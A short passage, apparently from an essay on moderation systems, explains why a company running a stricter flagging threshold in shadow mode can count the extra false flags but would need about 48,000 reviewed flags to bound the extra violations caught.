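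The company can count the additional false flags by running the stricter threshold in shadow mode, but counting the additional violations is much harder. If reviewers check a random 1,000 of the day's 16,000 new flags and find no violations, there could still be nearly 50 a day. To show that there is probably less than one a day, they would have to check about 48,000 flags, or three days' worth, which would take 12,000 hours. Few companies will do that, so they will usually have to choose the threshold without knowing how many more violations it would catch. They will have a better idea of how much damage a missed violation could do and whether anyone could repair it.
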